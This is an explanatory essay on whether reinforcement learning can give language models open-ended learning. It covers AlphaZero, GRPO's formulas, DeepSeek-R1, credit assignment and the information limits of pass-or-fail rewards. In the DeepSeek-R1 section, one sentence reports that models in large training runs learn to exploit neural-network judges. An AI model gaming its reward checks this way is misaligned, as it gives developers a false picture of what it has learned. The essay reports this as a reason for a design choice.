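# Whether reinforcement learning can give language models open-ended learning like a person's

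## What is claimed, and what human learning involves

Open-ended learning is learning with no fixed end point, in which each gain makes further gains possible, including some that no teacher supplied. People learn this way for most of their lives. A child picks up a language and later a trade, and after twenty years in the trade may do things in it that nobody had done before. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn differently. Developers train them in stages before release and, with few exceptions, change nothing inside them afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether one of those stages, reinforcement learning, could give models something like the human kind of learning if developers did enough of it. In reinforcement learning (RL), which is roughly a form of practice, a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and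 changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, learning in the strict sense means changing these weights.

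Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The network processes a vast body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers by experts. Both stages are imitative learning, in which the network has a text to reproduce and receives a correction at every token.

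In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score for the result, rather than being given text to reproduce. In an older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. The present dispute is mostly about a newer version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the model's code or comparing a final number with the known answer. In mid-2025, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that a single attempt at a mathematics or coding problem took between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and that the tasks under discussion for the next generation would take between one million and 100 million.

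An environment is the setting in which the model acts and the program checks its work, such as a copy of a software project with one feature missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

### Where a model can keep what it learns

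A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them. Anything the model picks up after release must therefore be stored in one of two other places.

The context window is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. It holds the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the model's own earlier work on the task. Transformer reported that several models could hold one to two million tokens by early 2026. Models get better at a task within a session by drawing on this material, which researchers call in-context learning, but the material is lost when the session ends.

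The other is written notes, which software around the model saves to a file or database and puts back into the context window when they seem relevant. This is how a chatbot can appear to remember a user from one week to the next. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note can carry a fact or an instruction across sessions, but it is more doubtful that it can carry a skill, because the model that reads it has exactly the same weights as before. Patel's analogy is a line of saxophone students, each of whom tries the instrument once and leaves written advice for the next beginner.

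A language model's context also holds far more detail per token than its weights do. Patel calculated the difference for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion 16-bit weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights can hold about 0.075 bits per token of training text, while the model stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. The weights are therefore a drastic compression of the training text. Patel thinks this compression is useful in itself, since a learner that cannot keep every detail has to find the general pattern.

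### The claim in its strongest form

The two figures come from *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast. In Patel's summary, the leading AI laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will give models general problem-solving skill. The models would then be able to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks, through errors, false starts and ambiguity, at which point the laboratories would more or less have built artificial general intelligence.

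Patel doubts this, but presents the optimists' replies to the obvious objections in their strongest form. One objection is that models need absurd amounts of practice. Patel puts their sample efficiency in training (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill) at a millionth of a person's. The optimists reply that a laboratory trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions. They care more about how quickly the finished model learns within a session, which more RL has visibly improved. Another objection is that the model's weights do not change on the job. The optimists reply that they may not need to. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, and a context window could hold six months of work, the model could learn the job within that window. The optimists also point out that larger models trained with more computing power solved many problems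 in language processing that had been considered fundamental.

Patel illustrates this bold claim with two tasks that nobody would have trained the model on. Such a model placed in Texas politics in 1948 should give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning a Senate seat than Johnson could give himself. If given 100 million dollars in 2002, it should build SpaceX.

Lambert's essay for Interconnects helps separate the strong claim from weaker ones that sound similar. Lambert expected that adding more tasks and subjects to existing RL methods would continue to work, but he was mildly pessimistic about training on tasks whose outcomes take hours or days to arrive. He thought that continually updating a model from its use in the world would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. The strong claim is that enough ordinary scaling makes that breakthrough unnecessary. Lambert has come close to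 saying this himself elsewhere, in a remark quoted by Transformer that if we keep scaling, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make a wider case for learning from practice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation of human data is nearing its limits. The good data are nearly used up, and they don't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that can only imitate also inherits its teachers' errors. If it had been trained on human thought 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by spirits. To get further, they argue, an agent has to act, see what happens and revise.

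Silver and Sutton propose more than longer training runs. They want agents that live in a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's models mostly handle short, separate episodes. They also want rewards to come from consequences in the world. A health assistant's reward, for instance, would depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep rather than on an expert's opinion of its advice, because an agent rewarded by a human judge cannot find a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. The laboratories, as Patel describes their bet, confine practice to prepared environments and end it when the model is released. Someone can accept the whole argument for experience and still reject that bet, as Sutton does.

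### Why AlphaZero makes the claim credible

Practice alone has produced knowledge on a large scale at least once. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It started with only the rules of each game, without human games to study or any information about what a piece such as the queen is worth, and at first it moved at random (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

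The core of the program is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two things: a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for the possible moves, and a number $v$, its estimate of how the game will end. Before each move the program searches ahead through possible continuations, concentrating on those that the network rates highly. The search yields a second list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it rests on looking ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this manner until it ends, and the rules then give the result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

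$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss shrinks as the network's predicted result approaches the actual one. The second shrinks as its initial move prediction approaches the search's result, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network a better target to match. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is.

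AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the finished version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it independently discovered the twelve openings most popular among human players. It also found strategies that people had not, and Silver and Sutton credit these with changing how people play chess and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts it as the first program to be both general and strong. It was general in that it used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and nothing that one network learned about chess helped another with Go.

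Board games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a computer can reproduce the game perfectly and look ahead without error. Each game ends in a clear result, and a program can play as many games as the available computers allow. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games, and the 700,000 training steps, at 4,096 positions each, drew on nearly 2.9 billion positions. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this type never progressed from such closed problems to open-ended ones, where the rewards are many and hard to define.

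Mathematics is closer to chess than most subjects are, because a program can check exactly whether a proof is correct. DeepMind's AlphaProof relied heavily on human knowledge at first, starting from about 100,000 formal proofs. It then generated 100 million more by practising with such a program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). So the method is not limited to games. It is still unclear how much of the world resembles games and proofs, and how much of the skill carries over to the parts that do not.

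### Five features of human learning

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, treats the human brain and AlphaZero as examples of the same broad kind of learner. In his account, what people learn lasts and builds on what they learned before, and they discover things that nobody showed them. Other writers add that people need few trials to learn and choose what to learn.

People mostly forget gradually. Transformer's article attributes this to a division of labour in the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately while the neocortex changes slowly. Ordinary artificial networks have no such arrangement, and training them on something new can abruptly destroy older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Human learning lasts while remaining flexible. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and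 How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, describes people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are and at first cannot walk at all. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

Byrnes stresses above all that learning builds on itself, and he explains this by distinguishing knowledge from information. Information, such as a colleague's name, fits into what a person already understands, while knowledge changes what that person can understand next. A teenager in her first number theory course could not understand the notes she will write as a research mathematician, even the parts in plain words, because they depend on concepts built on other concepts she has yet to learn.

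Discovery is harder to define, because it means different things for an individual and for humanity as a whole. Humanity invented language, mathematics and science without an outside teacher, and Byrnes often has achievements on that scale in mind. But most individuals get most of their knowledge from others. Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, pointed out to Sutton and Javed that people learn 10,000 years of accumulated results at school. Javed agreed, and added that an artificial learner's experience should also include contact with human culture. Sutton had argued earlier in the interview, however, that even ordinary learning includes things no one can demonstrate. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say it. A model could match an individual's ability to discover things and still fall far short of a civilisation's, so the two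 abilities need separate evidence.

The number of trials matters because much of what people face, such as an election, can't be repeated a thousand times. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, names how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the main differences between them and current AI. Human learning also involves choosing what to learn. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from whatever it happens to encounter and work out for itself what problem it is trying to solve. At present, people do most of this for the model.

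During training, AlphaZero's learning was lasting and cumulative, and it made real discoveries, but only within one game at a time. It needed billions of positions to do this, and its designers chose the game.

### The main sceptics

Byrnes thinks that language models owe most of their ability to imitation, and that a network with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a learner becomes by changing over years. Sutton thinks that a model whose weights never change after release has stopped learning, however much knowledge it contains. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. In mid-2026, Patel thought that many valuable skills allow too little repeatable practice for current methods, and that what a model learns on the job has to get back into its weights.

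Patel has since come to expect much faster progress. In November 2026 he wrote that he expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because he thinks AI will soon do AI research, which is full of checkable problems, as well as people do. But later that month he repeated that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and gave the example of GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job.

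## How reinforcement learning changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker scores each attempt. The training program then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The model has to learn from the differences between its own attempts, because nobody shows it a good answer.

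### One training step

For example, the training program might give the model eight attempts at a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The attempts differ because the program draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives at that position to every token in its vocabulary. An attempt may contain thousands of tokens of working before the final answer. The checker ignores the working and gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

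The program then compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the weights so that every token in an above-average attempt becomes slightly more probable where it occurred, and the tokens in a below-average attempt become less probable. The model then attempts the next problems with the new weights.

The mathematics behind this is the policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model, and each action is a token:

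$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model earns with those weights. $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and attempts. The problem is $q$, and the attempt $o$ has $|o|$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $o_t$, and the tokens before it are $o_{<t}$. $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the model's probability of producing $o_t$ given the problem and the earlier tokens. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the attempt did than expected.

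The reward enters the formula only as a number inside $A$, so the checker can be any program that returns a score. Training doesn't require knowing how a small change in the text would change that score. The formula also covers imitative learning. If an expert wrote $o$ and $A$ is always 1, it gives the ordinary supervised fine-tuning update.

### The group-relative version

The formula leaves open what to expect of an attempt. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from each point in the text. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced that network with the average score of the group. The result, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), maximises

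$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad L_i=\sum_{t}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref}]}{|o_i|}$$

where

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

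$G$ is the number of attempts at the problem, $o_i$ is attempt number $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $L_i$ is its contribution to the total, averaged over its tokens. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

The remaining parts keep the model from changing too much at once. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, which starts at 1, compares a token's current probability with its probability under $\pi_{old}$, the version of the model that generated the attempt. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum removes any gain from going further. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a good attempt had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 brings no further gain. $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ measures how far the model's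 probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two strong pushes up and six weaker pushes down sum to zero. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so a correct attempt counts for more when successes are rare.

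GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the group has to be fairly large. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than older methods. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per prompt for its first mathematics model, whose score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### When every attempt fails

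If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The top of the fraction is then 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is 0 as well, but programs add a tiny constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, so the advantage comes to exactly 0. Apart from the pull towards the reference model, the weights do not move. The same happens when all eight succeed. A group teaches something only if it contains both successes and failures, and the chance of that depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds:

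| Success rate on the problem | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain any success, so nearly all the computing power is wasted. If the base model assigns practically no probability to the right solution, the program never samples it and so can't reward it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* explains that its loss rises steeply when the model assigns near-zero probability to an example in the data, so the least likely examples produce the largest corrections. Reinforcement learning needs pretraining to produce a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

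Developers can get round this in several ways, such as starting with easier problems. If practice on related problems lifts the success rate on a hard one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, about 15% of groups of eight become useful. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a version of this in which developers test how hard each task is for the current model before training on it.

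Another remedy is to put hints in the prompt and later remove them. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues tried this in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. Their model had some extra pretraining on Q but solved none of the test problems before this training. At the start of training, half of the prompts contained two solved examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. After training with hints, the model solved 26.3% of the test problems without any help, compared with 5.0% after ordinary GRPO.

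Both of these models also received partial credit. Passing two of a problem's five tests gave a reward of 0.4, and passing all five added a bonus. Partial credit lets attempts differ in score even when none of them fully succeeds, which may explain why ordinary GRPO made any progress from a start of zero. Still, the model with partial credit and no hints rarely solved a whole problem, though it wrote valid Q 89% of the time and passed 27% of the tests. Hints don't always help either. When Agashe and colleagues replaced GRPO with a related algorithm, hints made the results worse on two of five puzzle types.

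*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on failed training runs and how to fix them, lists a reward stuck at zero first in its troubleshooting guide. Verma's 14-billion-parameter model could not learn to fix bugs in full software projects by practice, so Verma turned to instruction from a stronger model. Such remedies bring in knowledge from outside the practice, because someone has to order the tasks, write the examples or divide the goal into parts that a program can test.

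### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known public demonstration, describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained. The company skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

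The prompt told the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct result, which a program checked, and for using the tags. It avoided using a neural network as the judge because models in large training runs learn to exploit such judges.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH set rose from about 55% to 90%.

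DeepSeek tried to remove test questions from the training data, but says reworded copies of older questions may have remained. A Chinese olympiad held later in 2024, after the base model's data ended, is a better check. R1-Zero answered 88.1% of its questions correctly. The training run took a little over eight days on 512 processors, and DeepSeek put its cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

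The model's answers also grew steadily longer, though it was not rewarded for length. It used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. While solving one equation, the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its work. DeepSeek had not given it any examples of such checking.

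DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data contained many reasoning traces, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones. R1-Zero shows that practice can turn an occasional success into a reliable one without a teacher's demonstrations. A later section covers whether practice can also add abilities that the base model lacked altogether.

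R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to combining practice with imitation. It started from several thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples (mostly correct attempts by an earlier version) and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but was far better at following instructions and at general writing.

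### One score for thousands of tokens

An attempt by R1-Zero could run to 65,536 tokens, and the checker graded only the end of it. Working out which earlier choices deserve credit for the result is called the credit assignment problem. GRPO doesn't address this problem within an attempt and gives every token the same credit. In the worked example, each token in a correct attempt gets +1.73, whether it is part of the decisive idea, part of a false start or just punctuation.

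The method still works because errors partly cancel across the group. If all eight attempts are equally long and begin by squaring both sides, that step gets two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to about zero. A substitution that appears in both correct attempts and only one wrong one gets a net push of about +2.9. But if both correct attempts happen to open with "Let's see" and no wrong one does, that phrase gets about +3.5 even though it didn't help solve the problem. Such accidents average out only over more attempts and more problems, which is one reason this kind of practice takes millions of attempts.

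Some methods assign credit more finely. PPO's second network estimates the chance of success from each point onwards, much as AlphaZero's network estimates $v$ for each board position. DeepSeek found such estimates hard to make for long reasoning, since the model may later retract what it has just written. In DeepSeek's comparison on a small model, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO but did not beat it. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a judge that scores every step of the reasoning. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so a step no longer gets credit for the steps before it. The judge was a neural network, a kind of judge that DeepSeek later chose not to use for R1-Zero.

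### The recipe in late 2026

Published recipes still centre on GRPO, with modifications. According to *APPO* (2026), ByteDance's DAPO loosens GRPO's upper clipping limit, skips groups in which all scores are the same, weights the loss by token and adjusts the reward for overlong answers. Some teams also drop the penalty for moving away from a reference model, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

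The tasks have changed more than the formula. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools such as a search engine, and it got little practice on software projects because checking each attempt took too long. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, from October 2026, practised on complete tasks in a computer terminal, in software projects and in web search, with up to two hours for each attempt. It still made 16 attempts at each task, as DeepSeek-R1 had. DeepSeek now runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated practice computers) at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

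Some attempts can take hours longer than others, so developers no longer wait for a whole batch to finish before they update the weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the weights may even change several times during one attempt. The ratio $\rho$ then matters because the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the text. When an attempt fails because a sandbox crashes, the Solar developers remove it from the group so that the model doesn't learn to avoid actions that didn't cause the failure.

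Developers have also stopped using reinforcement learning to teach one model everything at once. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with GRPO and then combined more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. A student model generates its own attempts, and at every token a specialist provides its probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. NVIDIA combines its specialists the same way, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that assigns each family of tasks to the most suitable teacher model.

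Distillation largely solves credit assignment, because the student gets guidance on every token instead of one score at the end. But it needs a teacher that already has the skill. DeepSeek's teachers got their skills from fine-tuning and GRPO, so distillation only passes those skills on. To learn something no teacher has learned, a model still has to discover it in the reinforcement learning stage, where each attempt gets one score.

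### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this training is barely reinforcement learning. In the usual theory, an agent acts, its environment changes, partly by chance, and the agent chooses again in the new state. The standard description of a language model is simpler. The state is only the question plus the tokens written so far, so an action only adds a token, and the final reward is spread evenly over all tokens. They argue that under these assumptions the sequence of choices hardly matters, and a whole answer amounts to a single choice among a vast number of possible answers, which theorists call a contextual bandit.

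They then simplify the GRPO formula. If rewards are 0 or 1, the ratio is close to 1, and the length division and the reference penalty drop out, the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\left(A^{+}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}^{+}}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})+A^{-}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}^{-}}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right)\right]$$

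$\mathcal{G}^{+}$ is the set of correct attempts, which share the positive advantage $A^{+}$, and $\mathcal{G}^{-}$ is the set of wrong ones, which share the negative advantage $A^{-}$. The first half is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and the second half is supervised fine-tuning with the opposite sign on its wrong ones.

To test the equivalence, Samineni and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning of this kind with equal weights for right and wrong answers. On school arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 91.5%, against 92.1% with GRPO. The gap was larger on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to hit a target, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 65.9%, against 71.4% with GRPO. Training on wrong answers alone scored zero on Countdown. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the equivalence.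 It reports that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change the overall structure of the weights in nearly the same way. But models with similar structure can still behave differently, and the paper cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning generalised better.

The equivalence is largely sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The fine-tuning in these experiments uses new attempts from the current model, sorted by success, so it is already learning by trial and error. AlphaZero is trained in a similar way, and nobody concludes that it merely copied. The important difference is that AlphaZero's search improves on the network's first guess, while GRPO can only select among answers the model already gives.

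Samineni and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for why answers grow longer. GRPO divides by an answer's length, $|o_i|$, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. In their Countdown run, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO while correct ones grew only slightly, and training on correct answers alone kept both short. It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length. The model's accuracy also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the permitted length at step 8,200, so longer working seems to have helped, even if something else also encouraged it.

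All these experiments used questions that a model answers in one go. An agent that uses tools has to respond to output that it didn't write and couldn't have predicted with certainty, such as an error message from a test suite. Its actions can also have lasting effects, such as deleting a file. It chooses each command in a situation partly determined by its environment, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and practice can teach it to respond to what it finds.

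The second assumption still holds, though, and the reduction to fine-tuning depends mainly on it. The model's weights don't affect how a file system or a search engine behaves, so the environment's responses drop out of the gradient, leaving the same sum over the model's own tokens, with one advantage for each attempt. If an agent trained with plain GRPO works for two hours to fix a bug, the command that fixed it gets the same credit as forty others that did nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) lists such sparse rewards among the special difficulties of training agents.

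Some newer methods also drop the even split. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took from the same situation, so it can credit a single step. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks of up to 50 actions. The discount factor was 0.95, so the reward's weight fell by 5% with each step further from it, and the first of 50 actions received about 8% of the full weight. The objection therefore fairly describes much current practice, but not a limit on reinforcement learning as such. Its proponents agree in the NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, where they write that they still believe reinforcement learning in the wider sense can be a great tool for language models and call for a better formulation of the task.

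## How much each practice attempt teaches

An attempt at a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but the checker returns only a pass or a fail, which limits how much any learner can find out from the attempt. This limit is low enough that some researchers regard reinforcement learning as a minor source of language models' abilities, even though AI laboratories devote a large share of their computing power to it.

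### The most that a pass or a fail can tell

In information theory, an unlikely event carries more information than a likely one. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is one bit for the toss of a fair coin and about ten for something with a chance of 1 in 1,000. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a pass carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and a fail carries $\log_2(1/(1-p))$. Weighting each result by how often it happens gives the average for one attempt, known as the binary entropy:

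$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

An attempt at a problem that the model solves half the time gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ bit on average, the most that any success rate can give. If the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, a pass would give about ten bits, but passes are so rare that they add only 0.010 bits to the average. Failures add another 0.0014 bits, because each one is almost certain in advance. The total is about 0.011 bits, so the model needs about 88 attempts to get as much information as it could from one attempt at a problem it solves half the time. A problem that it solves 999 times in 1,000 gives the same small amount of information per attempt.

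Imitative learning escapes this limit because the text contains the right answer. For an answer one token long, the two compare as follows:

| Chance of giving the right answer | Told only pass or fail | Shown the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 bits | 17 bits |

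Patel made this comparison in 2025. The last row represents a blind guess from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In pretraining, a model that can't yet continue "The sky is" is given the correct word, "blue", and can adjust at once. In reinforcement learning, it would guess "halcyon" and be marked wrong, then "serendipity", and so on through the vocabulary. Patel added that each tenfold rise in the success rate tends to take about the same amount of computing power. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 takes nearly five such steps, and reinforcement learning is informative only during the last one.

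Self-play matches a learner against an equally strong opponent, which keeps its chance of winning near one half, where each result is informative. AlphaZero learned from game results and also from the move probabilities its search produced at every position, so its success is poor evidence for what a learner can achieve with a single bit per attempt.

A language model's attempt is much longer than one token, but the limit does not grow with its length. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article led by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, gives a short proof. In the policy gradient, the update from one attempt is $G = S \cdot A$. Here $S$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the attempt likelier, and $A$ is the advantage. The model wrote the attempt before anyone scored it, so $S$ contains no information about what the checker rewards,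 and all of that information has to come in through $A$. If $R$ is the unknown reward rule and $A$ can take $B$ different values, then

$$I(G;R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

where $I(G;R)$ is the information that the update carries about the rule, given everything that happened earlier in training. With pass-or-fail scoring this comes to roughly one bit per attempt, whether the attempt has 100 tokens or 100,000. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could therefore supply about 5.3 million bits, or 660 kilobytes, to a model with 671 billion weights.

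Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a token of ordinary text provides up to 16 bits of information to an untrained model, and about 3 bits once training is well under way and the model can predict most words from context. In reinforcement learning, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. Reasoning attempts in 2025 ran past 10,000 tokens, so each token provided less than 0.0001 bits, and for agentic tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is less than a millionth of a bit. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in the same month that reinforcement learning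 draws supervision through a straw.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model little per attempt when it scores only the outcome, but other kinds of practice could teach more. Partial credit adds slightly more information, though Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Thinking Machines Lab points to algorithms that also train the learner to predict what its surroundings will do next, which could teach it far more from each attempt. People seem to learn in a similar way. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company, who has learned much more from the last one than whether it succeeded.

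### Byrnes's case for imitation

In July 2026, Byrnes gave these calculations as the first of several reasons to think that language models still owe most of their ability to imitative learning. He acknowledged that reinforcement learning matters, but compared it to an elephant in the room and imitative learning to Mount Everest.

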